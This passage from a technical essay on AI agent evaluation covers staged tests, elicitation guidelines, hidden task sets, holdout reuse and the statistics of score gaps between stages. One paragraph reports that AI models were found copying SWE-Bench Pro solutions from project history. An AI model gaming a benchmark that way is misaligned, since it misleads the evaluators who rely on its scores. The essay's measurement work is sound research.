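| Real, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept | Make a good-faith effort | Leave it |
| Tradeoff, such as using one tool too often | Make a reasonable effort, at least on the five most important kinds | Leave what remains, or choose to treat tradeoffs as spurious and fix them |

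Evaluators stop tuning when they have dealt with every spurious failure and one of two other conditions holds: they have addressed all the other major types of failure, or they have addressed the five biggest causes and new causes are still appearing.

To apply these rules, evaluators need to recognise spurious failures. METR counts a failure of an agent's habits as spurious if it recurs, mostly errs in the same direction, and is something an attentive person without special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct. For example, always assuming that a task is easier than it is would be a spurious failure, while misjudging in both directions how much budget an approach will use would be a real one. Outside reviewers can then read the test transcripts and check that each remaining failure is explained and is of a type the rules allow evaluators to leave unfixed.

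METR permits these repairs because it wants to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation. Counting a crashed run as a success is reasonable if anyone who stole the model would soon fix the crash. But in a staged test, the repairs also change the stage gap. Suppose 9 of System A's 67 failures in the unseen stage happened because the agent software cut off the end of the user's complaint. The score is 33% without repairs and 42% if all nine runs are counted as successes. Leaving the bug in place would exaggerate the gap, because the evaluators had already removed such bugs from the development runs. But repairing too generously would amount to tuning on the unseen stage. It is probably safest to apply the same written criteria at every stage and report the score with and without repairs.

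The guidelines treat a development score well above the test score as a warning sign of overfitting. The sign is stronger if the system also fails in different ways on the two sets. When it appears, METR recommends running a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development set. If that version does better on the test tasks, the tuning has hurt performance on them.

METR had not yet tried the whole method, so the "five biggest causes" rule is only a sensible starting point, and nobody had shown that five is the right number.

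### Current practice and the single-benchmark split

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's research teams use. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, guard against leaks between tuning and test data, and account for differences between the two sets. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute says that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks, which is a good reason to measure elicitation on more than one kind of task.

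The guidance that the International Network issued in July 2026 gives numbers, and credits the underlying three-way split to the UK institute. Evaluators divide the items of a benchmark into separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which evaluators do not look at until tuning is complete

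For a benchmark of 200 items, this could mean 4 items to explore, 146 to tune on and 50 for the final result. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of a set usually matters more. An evaluator with 10,000 items doesn't need to tune on 7,000 of them. The network describes using the same data for tuning and for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

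The exploratory and tuning sets together correspond to the development set of a staged test, and the evaluation set corresponds to the same-family stage. Splitting one benchmark cannot normally produce a stage with tasks further from the development set. If System A's evaluators divide their Python faults at random, at any ratio, both parts will contain faults in Python libraries with a failing test. The final score will show whether the tuning was fitted to particular faults, but not how the tuned agent copes with Java or with a vague complaint from a user. A benchmark that spans many families could supply a later stage, but only if evaluators hold back entire families instead of a share of each.

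The network's document covers only automated evaluations that already exist, and excludes building new ones and interpreting results. It also leaves evaluations of agents to other publications, although according to the document many of its practices apply to them. An evaluator who follows it carefully will have one good held-out score but no advice on building a related or unseen stage.

### Keeping later tasks hidden

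The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, divides its tasks by who could have seen them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks for ARC-AGI-1. Nobody has published the semi-private tasks, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers, where they could leak. The private tasks are for systems that can run offline. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation used the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 for interim scores during its competition and kept the 120 private tasks for the final scores.

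Hidden tasks can still be closely related to public ones. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents a system that scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set, on which it was tuned, and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The paper concludes that overfitting was limited. That is a fair conclusion about new tasks from the same family, though with 120 tasks in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The same system scored 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and the paper calls this a fully blind test because nobody used ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the design. The hidden tasks may well have been new to the designer, but it is doubtful that the design used no ARC-AGI-1 tasks at all, because the designer also used ARC-AGI-2's public training set, which contains tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1 according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

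ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a staged design. It has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The private games deliberately use a wider range of rules and overlap little with the public ones. They are also considerably harder for both people and AI systems, so a drop in scores from public to private games may reflect the added difficulty as well as the unfamiliar rules.

Developers can prepare for the kind of task in a benchmark even when the tasks themselves are secret. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, where someone builds a system knowing the games it will face, from domain-specific overfitting, where someone trains a system on many similar games or gives it strategies for ARC-AGI-3 in general. Keeping the games private prevents task-specific overfitting. To limit domain-specific overfitting, the foundation's official leaderboard includes only general-purpose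 systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, and the foundation runs them without a harness.

An early experiment helped persuade the foundation to exclude harnesses. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness did transfer almost completely to one of them. The foundation concluded that performance with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games, but the result is better evidence that transfer varied greatly from game to game. An average over all the games would have hidden this variation.

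Evaluators can also write new tasks. Generating new versions of old ones takes little effort, but *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes that, for its grid puzzles, a new random seed changes the instances but not the rules. The benchmark's developers therefore wrote new rules for a private set and kept 50 of 98 candidates. They checked that programs that solve the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks could not reproduce any of the candidates. They also ran each candidate's own solution on all 1,920 public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and dropped the six candidates that matched between one and three public tasks. Participants send their code to the organisers, who keep the tasks.

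These checks can detect a duplicated rule even if the grids look different, but they cannot detect a new rule assembled from familiar parts, or a match with puzzles that a company has generated privately for training. Few other fields have tasks whose solutions are short programs, so evaluators of legal or medical work would need experts to make a similar comparison by hand.

An independent body can hold the tasks instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for this in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them in a sequestered environment, which keeps the data away from the participants. The programme began with three tests and results from a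 single model. It has four phases, which differ in scale and are not transfer stages. NIST will accept a very limited number of additional tests and models at first, then a small number, then a large number, and will then keep expanding, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

AITE could supply an unseen stage for a system tuned elsewhere, especially in a field where the system's developers have no data. It doesn't yet provide a sequence of stages. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first tests involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), reviewing variants in the human genome and recognising public safety events in images. NIST scores them with a mean squared error, an average error rate and a detection cost. The differences between these scores would be meaningless, so evaluators would have to put the results on a common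 scale before comparing them. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that the results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", but expects that some generalisation may become possible once there are many tests.

### Near and far tasks with a frozen harness

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteEvolver*, tested an agent that analyses satellite images and extends its own harness. During tuning, the agent searches online for tools it lacks and writes down procedures that worked. The researchers split two benchmarks 7:3 into tuning and test tasks, froze the harness for each test and kept the test results out of later tuning. They divided the test tasks into a near subset, similar to the tuning tasks, and a far subset, "unseen" during tuning. No test task had appeared in tuning, so "unseen" presumably means that the kind of task was new. The table gives the gain over the starting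 harness in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tools at the start | Gain on near tasks | Gain on far tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | Some missing | 32.1 | 14.3 |
| Earth-Bench | All available | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenEarthAgent-Bench | Some missing | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenEarthAgent-Bench | All available | 10.8 | 9.1 |

The gain was larger on near tasks in all four comparisons, which a single result for the whole test set would not have shown. But the far results are very uncertain. The percentages imply that the far subsets contained only about 14 and 11 tasks, so the gain of 14.3 points is two more tasks solved, and the gain of 9.1 points is one. The figures are also not fully consistent. In the third row, the near and far gains together imply 12 more tasks solved out of 94, but the paper's overall gain of 19.15 points implies 18.

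The far subsets may be small because Xu and colleagues tried to keep the mix of task categories similar in the tuning and test sets. This is good practice for a same-family stage, but it leaves few tasks of any unfamiliar kind. If they had first set aside several whole categories, they could have chosen how many far tasks to include.

They also tested the harness before tuning and after each of eight rounds of tuning, always on the same test tasks. They didn't use the results to tune the harness. But accuracy rose and later fell, and anyone who used these scores to pick the best of the nine versions would be selecting on the test set.

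### What reuse costs

Choosing between systems on a held-out set inflates the winner's score, just as choosing prompts on a development set does. Suppose evaluators try 20 configurations on a stage of 100 tasks, each configuration truly solves 50% of such tasks, and their errors are independent. By the same calculation as for the 50 prompts, the winner will score about 59% on average. The chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 44%.

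The errors are rarely independent, because the configurations share a model and are tested on the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves and the winner appears to score about 55%. Treating the errors as independent therefore tends to overstate how much picking the best of a fixed list inflates the winning score.

The damage can be much greater when people use each result to decide what to try next. Suppose a stage consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits random answers 20 times, learning only the total score each time. The participant reverses all the answers in any submission that scored below 50%, then settles each question by a majority vote of the submissions. On average, the combined answers will score about 64% on these questions, because the total scores gave some information about the answer key, but only 50% on any others.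 With 100 random submissions, the average score on these questions rises to about 79%, whereas keeping the best of the 100 would give 62% or 63%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of reuse adaptive, because the choice of what to test depends on earlier results. Standard corrections for multiple testing don't apply, because they assume a list of candidates fixed in advance.

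*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC-AGI-1 used the same 100 private tasks in all four major competitions between 2020 and 2024, and that an estimated 10,000 scores were disclosed. The tasks stayed secret, but participants could see how each change to a system moved its score. The paper calls this a substantial risk, though the number of disclosed scores doesn't show how much they were inflated. The inflation may have been limited, since the leading ImageNet models kept nearly the same ranking on a re-made test set after researchers had reused the original for years. Participants trying to improve a system usually do less damage to a test than someone deliberately extracting its answers.

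### Releasing less information

One remedy is to tell people less about their results. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, uses one part of the test data for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final ranking. It also limits how often participants may resubmit. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still be inflated.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout puts an algorithm, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits something to check, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout compares the value on the training data with the value on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ, Thresholdout returns a value with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number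 that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

A second method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is at least 60%. After k answers, the analyst has seen one of at most 2^k possible histories, so the chance of being misled is at most 2^k times what it would have been with no answers. For a stage of 100 tasks, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a single score is at least 15 points too high to 1.1%. After six answers the bound is 71%, which is almost useless. With 1,000 tasks, the starting chance is so small that the bound is still about 3% after 60 answers. The bound grows more slowly if nearly all the answers are the expected ones, because fewer histories are then possible.

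Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for leaderboards. When a participant submits a new system, the organiser compares its score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score, so the participant can't use small lucky gains to guide later submissions. With k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the worst error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), ignoring constants, while under Kaggle's method it can grow with √k. The rule changed the leaderboard very little when they applied it to files from a real Kaggle competition in which little overfitting had occurred.

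The proven guarantees require far more data than most agent evaluations have. With a margin of 5 points and 20 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound requires more than 30,000 test items to ensure, with 95% probability, that the published score is within 10 points of the true score. This is a worst case, and the rule may work well with much less data, but the proof does not cover a stage of 100 tasks. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A company that submits many model versions through several teams is in much the same position as a participant with several accounts.

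The Ladder also tracks only the best result so far, but a test of elicitation also needs the untuned system's score, which is usually lower. Thresholdout fits later stages badly because its guarantee assumes that the training and held-out data are independent draws from the same source, so that a difference between them indicates overfitting. System A's Python and Java scores would probably differ even if nobody had overfitted, and nearly every check would then use up some of the budget.

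For stages of around a hundred tasks, the safest approach is to use each set for one decision, log every look at the results, and retire the set if anyone changes the system because of what they saw. Retired sets are harder to replace at the later stages. If evaluators tune on some of the tasks in the same-family stage, they can write more Python faults. But if they read System A's failures in the unseen stage and add a hint to its prompt about programs that wait for each other, new faults of that kind would belong to the same-family stage, even if the evaluators kept them carefully hidden. A new unseen stage would need a different kind of fault.

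## What a fall in score between stages means

System A scored 66% on new tasks from its development families and 33% on tasks from unfamiliar families. A fall like this can have at least five causes, only one of which is that the agent's ability failed to carry over. Telling them apart takes further measurements.

### Five causes of a stage gap

The study that re-made ImageNet's test set in 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gives a formula to start from. Call the original test set S and the new one S′, and treat each as a sample from a much larger pool of possible items, D and D′. If a(S) is a model's accuracy on S, its fall in accuracy has three parts:

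a(S) − a(S′) = [a(S) − a(D)] + [a(D) − a(D′)] + [a(D′) − a(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, a(S) − a(D), is the amount by which tuning on the old set inflated the old score. The distribution gap, a(D) − a(D′), is the difference in score caused by systematic differences between the old and new pools. The remaining gap, a(D′) − a(S′), is due to chance in which items were drawn for the new set.

The distribution gap is too coarse for a staged test because it combines tasks that are harder for everybody, tasks that need something this system cannot do, and broken tasks. Separating these gives five causes of a fall in score.

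| Cause | What it could look like for System A | Added measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Anyone would take longer to find these faults | A reference group attempts every stage |
| Overfitting to the development set | The prompt contains advice that helps only with Python libraries | The untuned version runs on every stage |
| Ability that does not carry over | The agent can repair a fault only if a failing test points to it | Matched tasks that differ in one feature |
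| Faulty tasks or scoring | The hidden checks reject correct repairs | Experts audit a random sample from every stage |
| Chance | The stage happens to contain unusually awkward faults | More tasks from more families, repeated runs and a margin of error |

If the score of System A's untuned version also falls by 33 points between the same-family and unseen stages, tuning probably did not cause the fall. Tuning that fits particular tasks should already have shown up at the same-family stage, but tuning that fits a whole kind of task may not show up until the unseen stage.

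Evaluators often estimate how much of a fall in score comes from other causes, subtract that, and attribute the remainder to a failure of ability. The remainder includes every error in those estimates, so matched tasks are a more direct test. The evaluators could take 50 faults from the unseen stage and give the agent each one twice, in separate runs, once with a failing test and once with only the user's complaint. Because the fault is the same in both runs, any systematic difference must come from the missing test. People also find faults more slowly without a failing test, so the reference group should attempt both versions, with different people on each.

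The audit should include tasks that the agent passed. An auditor who reads only the failures will find checks that are too strict, which lower the score, but miss checks that are too lax, which raise it.

### Reference groups and the choice of scale

Suppose professional programmers attempt System A's three later stages and solve 90%, 85% and 70% of the tasks. The tasks evidently get harder for them too with each stage. The share of System A's fall that this explains depends on how the evaluators measure a fall.

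| From the same-family to the unseen stage | System A | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 66% to 33% | 90% to 70% |
| Fall in percentage points | 33 | 20 |
| Share of the earlier success rate kept | 50% | 78% |
| Increase in the failure rate | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.37 | 1.35 |

System A's score falls 13 points more than the professionals' score. But the professionals do worse when judged by failure rate, because theirs triples while System A's only doubles. The two falls are almost equal when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a success rate p.

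Subtracting points assumes that harder tasks lower every solver's score by the same number of points. That cannot be true in general, because a solver who starts at 15% cannot lose 20 points. The log-odds scale fits the assumption that a solver's log-odds on a task equal the solver's ability minus the task's difficulty. Under that assumption, if every task becomes harder by the same amount, every solver's log-odds fall equally. System A scored 33% on the unseen stage. Applying the professionals' log-odds fall of 1.35 to System A predicts 33.5%, while subtracting 20 points predicts 46%.

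Log-odds are usually the better default, but they can mislead as well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* works through a closely related model in which task difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A solver with skill s then has an average accuracy of Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If scores go through the inverse of Φ (the probit scale, which behaves much like log-odds), the results of many solvers on two test sets lie on a straight line with slope

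√(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Everyone's score falls by the same amount only if the slope of second-set scores against first-set scores is 1, which requires both sets to have the same spread of difficulty. If the second set is more varied, the slope is below 1 and strong solvers fall further than weak ones, even when their ability carries over fully. Evaluators need several reference groups of different strength to estimate the slope. They can then check whether System A falls below the line those groups form.

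Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the scores. If they didn't, and the scales give different results, as they do here, the safest conclusion is that difficulty could account for anywhere from 20 to all 33 points of the fall.

Comparing scores with a reference group's also cannot distinguish hard tasks from broken ones, so the audit has to come before the comparison. Suppose an audit finds that 20 of the 100 unseen tasks have checks that nobody could pass, and that the same-family stage has none. Without the broken tasks, System A solves 33 of 80, or 41%, and the professionals solve 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The fall in log-odds is then 0.25 for the professionals and 1.02 for System A. The broken tasks had made the stage look hard for everyone, which hid a large fall specific to System A.

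### When people and machines find different tasks hard

The comparison with professionals assumes that tasks that are harder for them are harder for System A to the same degree, and there is some evidence against this. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed the answers of 22 large language models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that their writers labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or expert-level. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the three levels of question had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult for them.

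NIST offers two explanations. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. The second would be less worrying for a reference group, because evaluators can measure how often professionals succeed instead of asking for difficulty labels. But professionals' success rates can also mislead evaluators about what is hard for an agent. A programmer may struggle with a fault because it requires reading 40 files, which an agent can do in a minute. The agent may struggle instead to work out what a user meant by "it freezes sometimes".

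The professionals should be equally familiar with the work in every stage and have the same time and materials throughout. If they mostly write Python libraries and have rarely dealt with concurrent programs, some of their 20-point fall is their own failure to transfer a skill, and subtracting it from System A's fall would hide the same failure there.

Older AI systems are a cheaper reference group than professionals, and the tasks they find hard probably overlap more with those System A finds hard. But they learned from much the same public code as System A, so they may share its weaknesses. Their scores could then fall because their skills also fail to carry over, and evaluators could again mistake that failure for harder tasks. Professionals and older systems err for different reasons, so if System A's score falls further than both of theirs, harder tasks become a less convincing explanation.

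### How much of a gap could be chance

The fall from System A's same-family stage to its related stage is 15 points, from 66% to 51%, with 100 tasks in each. If every task is an independent draw, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 points. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 28.5 points.

Tasks from one family are rarely independent, because an agent that fails one of them tends to fail the others. Suppose each stage has ten families of ten tasks and the correlation between results within a family is 0.2. The variance of each stage's score then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so each stage gives about as much information as 36 independent tasks. The margin of error on the 15-point fall grows by a factor of √2.8, to about 23 points, so that fall could now be due to chance. The 33-point fall to the unseen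 stage is still larger than its margin of about 22 points.

Writing more tasks for the same ten families does little to reduce the margin. With 100 tasks in each family, ten times as many as now, it is still more than 19 points. Keeping the total at 100 tasks but spreading them over fifty families, two in each, would reduce it to about 15.

The professionals' scores are uncertain too. If one professional attempts each task once and all the results are independent, System A's score fell 13 points further than the professionals', with a margin of error of about 17 points. On the log-odds scale, the difference is 0.02, with a margin of about 1. Neither scale establishes that System A fell further, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. The margins would be somewhat narrower if System A and the professionals tended to fail the same tasks. A hundred tasks per stage can be enough to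 detect a large fall, but they are too few to measure precisely how much each cause contributed.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

These margins treat the tasks in a stage as a sample, but evaluators sometimes want to know only how a system does on those tasks. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

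The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often about the same, but their uncertainty differs. The benchmark estimate is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and enough repeated runs remove nearly all of that uncertainty. The estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which questions the writers happened to include, which repeated runs can't change. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid margins of error for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

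The report's main proposal is to use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not yet among AI evaluators. In a simple version, the log-odds that system i answers question j correctly are

log-odds(p_ij) = a_i − d_j

where a_i is the system's ability and d_j is the question's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a single distribution, and estimates that distribution from the answers of all the systems together. On the data from the 22 models, this gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as plain averages, with narrower margins. The price is stronger assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

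Such a model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Some table questions were much harder than others, whereas the argument questions were more alike but the models' answers to each one varied more from run to run. More runs per question would therefore help most with the arguments, and more questions would help most with the tables.

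Generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. An evaluator who fits a mixed model to System A's results on Python faults can estimate, with a margin of error, how it would do on more Python faults of the same kinds. Java faults and vague complaints lie outside the distribution from which the Python faults' difficulties were drawn, so a narrow margin on the same-family stage is no evidence of how System A would do on them. Adding a random effect for each family would extend the claim to new families, but only those that resemble a random draw from the same source, and the families in an unseen stage are chosen because they differ.

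### How the choice of pictures changed ImageNet scores

The re-creation of ImageNet is the best-known attempt to explain a fall in score between stages. Many people suspected that models had overfit to the old test set after years of reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports a test of this using 10,000 new pictures from the same website and a similar period, labelled by paid workers who were given nearly the same instructions. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the version of the new set that most closely matched the old one.

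The drop was too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about one point. The paper also argues that overfitting doesn't explain it. Newer models had been tuned on the old pictures for more years, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most. But the best model lost 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older network, lost 12.5, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Across all the models, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

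This argument depends partly on the scale used to measure the fall. In log-odds, the best model's score fell by 0.62, slightly more than the older AlexNet's 0.50. Even so, the ranking barely changed, so overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause. The paper acknowledges that reusing the test set could have caused a similar fall for every model, which its comparison would miss.

The experiment's most useful result is about difficulty. The researchers recorded the share of labellers who agreed that each picture showed the named object, then built three test sets with different rules for choosing pictures.

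| Average agreement among labellers | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same collection of candidates, yet the selection rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points. But agreement among labellers was 71% on the old set and 73% on one of the new sets, so by this measure the new set should have been slightly easier, and the models scored almost 12 points lower on it. Agreement evidently did not capture everything that made the new pictures harder, so the paper treats the difference between the pools as its leading but unproven hypothesis.

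### New objects in familiar robot tasks

When a gap is small, its interpretation can depend on chance and the choice of scale. In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The benchmark has 26 simulated tasks, such as making a sandwich or sorting utensils. They trained every model on the same 6,600 demonstrations, then compared results from 130 episodes under familiar conditions with results from 510 test episodes with new backgrounds, new objects or reworded instructions. Their retention ratio is the success rate on the test divided by the rate under familiar conditions.

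| Model | Familiar conditions | Test | Fall in points | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44.9% | 41.0% | 3.9 | 0.91 |
| XVLA | 28.3% | 24.7% | 3.6 | 0.87 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1% | 27.6% | 5.5 | 0.83 |
| π0 | 41.3% | 34.4% | 6.9 | 0.83 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that π0.5 retains the most performance. It ranks first by their ratio, but XVLA lost fewer points. Chance could also account for the ranking. Over three runs, π0.5's score under familiar conditions had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Raising or lowering that score by one standard deviation would change its ratio to 0.84 or 1.01, a range wider than the spread among all four models. The three runs also reused the same episodes, so the standard deviation leaves out any variation from the choice of episodes.

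The ratio also depends on which changes a test includes. On a separate set of 154 episodes in which only the objects were new, InternVLA-A1 scored 20.8%, or 0.63 of its familiar score. The new objects may be harder to grip, but no reference group attempted the episodes to check this. The motion planner that generated the demonstrations for 19 of the tasks might have served as one. The EBench test is a same-family stage because the tasks were the same throughout, so a ratio of 0.91 doesn't indicate how well a model would do on a task outside these 26.

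### Six stages for a planning model

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full staged test. They trained a small network called EmbedPlan to predict how an action changes a situation, such as how a pile of blocks will look after a robot arm lifts one. They used nine domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, each with several problems. The network ranks 128 candidate situations and succeeds if the right one is in its top five, so random guessing would succeed 3.9% of the time.

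| Protocol | What is new in the test | Source of the wrong candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Single steps | The whole domain | 99.7% |
| Plan-Variant | Plans for familiar problems | Alternative plans for the same problem | 51.2% |
| Extrapolation | Problems | The same problem | 54.6% |
| Multi-Domain | Problems, with one model for all nine domains | The same problem | 37.2% |
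| Leave-One-Out | A domain, after training on the other eight | The whole new domain | 9.2% |
| Cross-Domain | A domain, after training on one other | The whole new domain | 6.6% |

Unfamiliar problems may not account for the whole 45-point fall in the last column, because the wrong candidates also change. In Interpolation, most of them come from other problems and are easy to reject, while in Extrapolation they come from the same problem and look much like the right answer. Shlomi and colleagues therefore treat the 45 points as an upper bound on how much unfamiliar problems lower the score. Plan-Variant has the most confusing candidates of all, and its score is lower than Extrapolation's even though its problems are familiar.

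The EmbedPlan study also tested a rule that always predicts no change. The rule is a useful reference because it learns nothing, so it has no learning that could fail to transfer. On three of the domains, the rule's first choice was right 46.9% of the time in Interpolation and 3.3% in Extrapolation, while EmbedPlan's was right 95.4% and 21.4% of the time. The rule fell by 44 percentage points and EmbedPlan by 74, or by 3.3 and 4.3 in log-odds. On either scale, harder candidates could account for more than half of EmbedPlan's fall.

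Faulty tasks are an unlikely explanation. Another reference program, which works out explicit rules from the symbolic facts behind each description, learned from the same training data and scored 99.8% on the unfamiliar problems in those three domains. The answers were therefore correct, and the training data contained enough information to find them. Shlomi and colleagues then kept EmbedPlan's network but replaced its input, a language model's numerical summary of the text, with counts of short strings of letters. Success rose from 56.8% to 79.4%, which means that much of the failure came from the summary rather than from how the network used it.

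The result for new domains is easier to interpret because the wrong candidates come from a whole domain, as they do in Interpolation. A network trained on the same domain it was tested on scored 99.7% in Interpolation, so confusing candidates cannot explain the score of 6.6% on new domains. An untrained network scores 4.2%, so almost nothing that EmbedPlan learned in one domain carried over to another. The exception was training on a domain where a ferry moves cars and testing on parcel delivery, which scored 22.3%, perhaps because both involve carrying objects between places.

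### Public and commercial software tasks

Most published stage gaps lack references like these. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 software tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and the 858 held-out tasks, which mirror the public set, come from 12 others. The 276 commercial tasks come from 18 private codebases that start-ups supplied. Commercial code is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so a lower score on the commercial tasks might mean that models had partly memorised the public projects.

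Scores on the sets are comparable only if the runs had the same limits. The paper's main results for the public set come from runs without the $2 spending limit used in its earlier runs, while the commercial results appear to come from those earlier runs.

| Model | Public, no spending limit | Public, limited | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not reported | 22.7% | 17.8% |
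| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8.5 points lower on private code under matching limits. The gap between the first and last columns is 34 points, but those columns use different limits.

GPT-5's matched fall of 10.2 points would have a margin of error of about 5 points if the tasks were independent, but results within a project are correlated. On some public projects every model solved under 10% of the tasks, and on others some models solved more than half. If the correlation within a project were 0.2, as in the System A example, the margin would be about 15 points.

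The cause is also open. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to business code being hard to navigate. On the benchmark's web page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs calls the private tasks harder but also presents the fall as a more realistic measure of generalisation. No group of programmers attempted both sets of tasks, which would have helped decide between these explanations.

Faulty tasks could also have produced some of the gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions, some instructions omit requirements or mislead, and some tests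 accept incomplete work. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Not all of these faults lower scores. OpenAI reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models taking solutions from the projects' recorded history.

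OpenAI's percentages cover only the public set, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how many commercial tasks are broken. If GPT-5 passed none of the broken tasks in the limited runs, its score on sound public tasks would be 37%. The gap would then grow from 10 points to 21 if every commercial task is sound. If half are broken, its score on the sound commercial tasks would be 31% and the gap would shrink to 6 points.

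The held-out set would give a cleaner test of overfitting, because its projects are the same kind as the public ones but are mainly different in being secret. If a model scored 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the held-out ones, the difficulty of business code would not easily explain the drop. Scale Labs keeps the held-out set for internal evaluations and future analysis, and does not plan to publish results from it on the public leaderboards.

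## Whether an evaluation predicts results on new tasks

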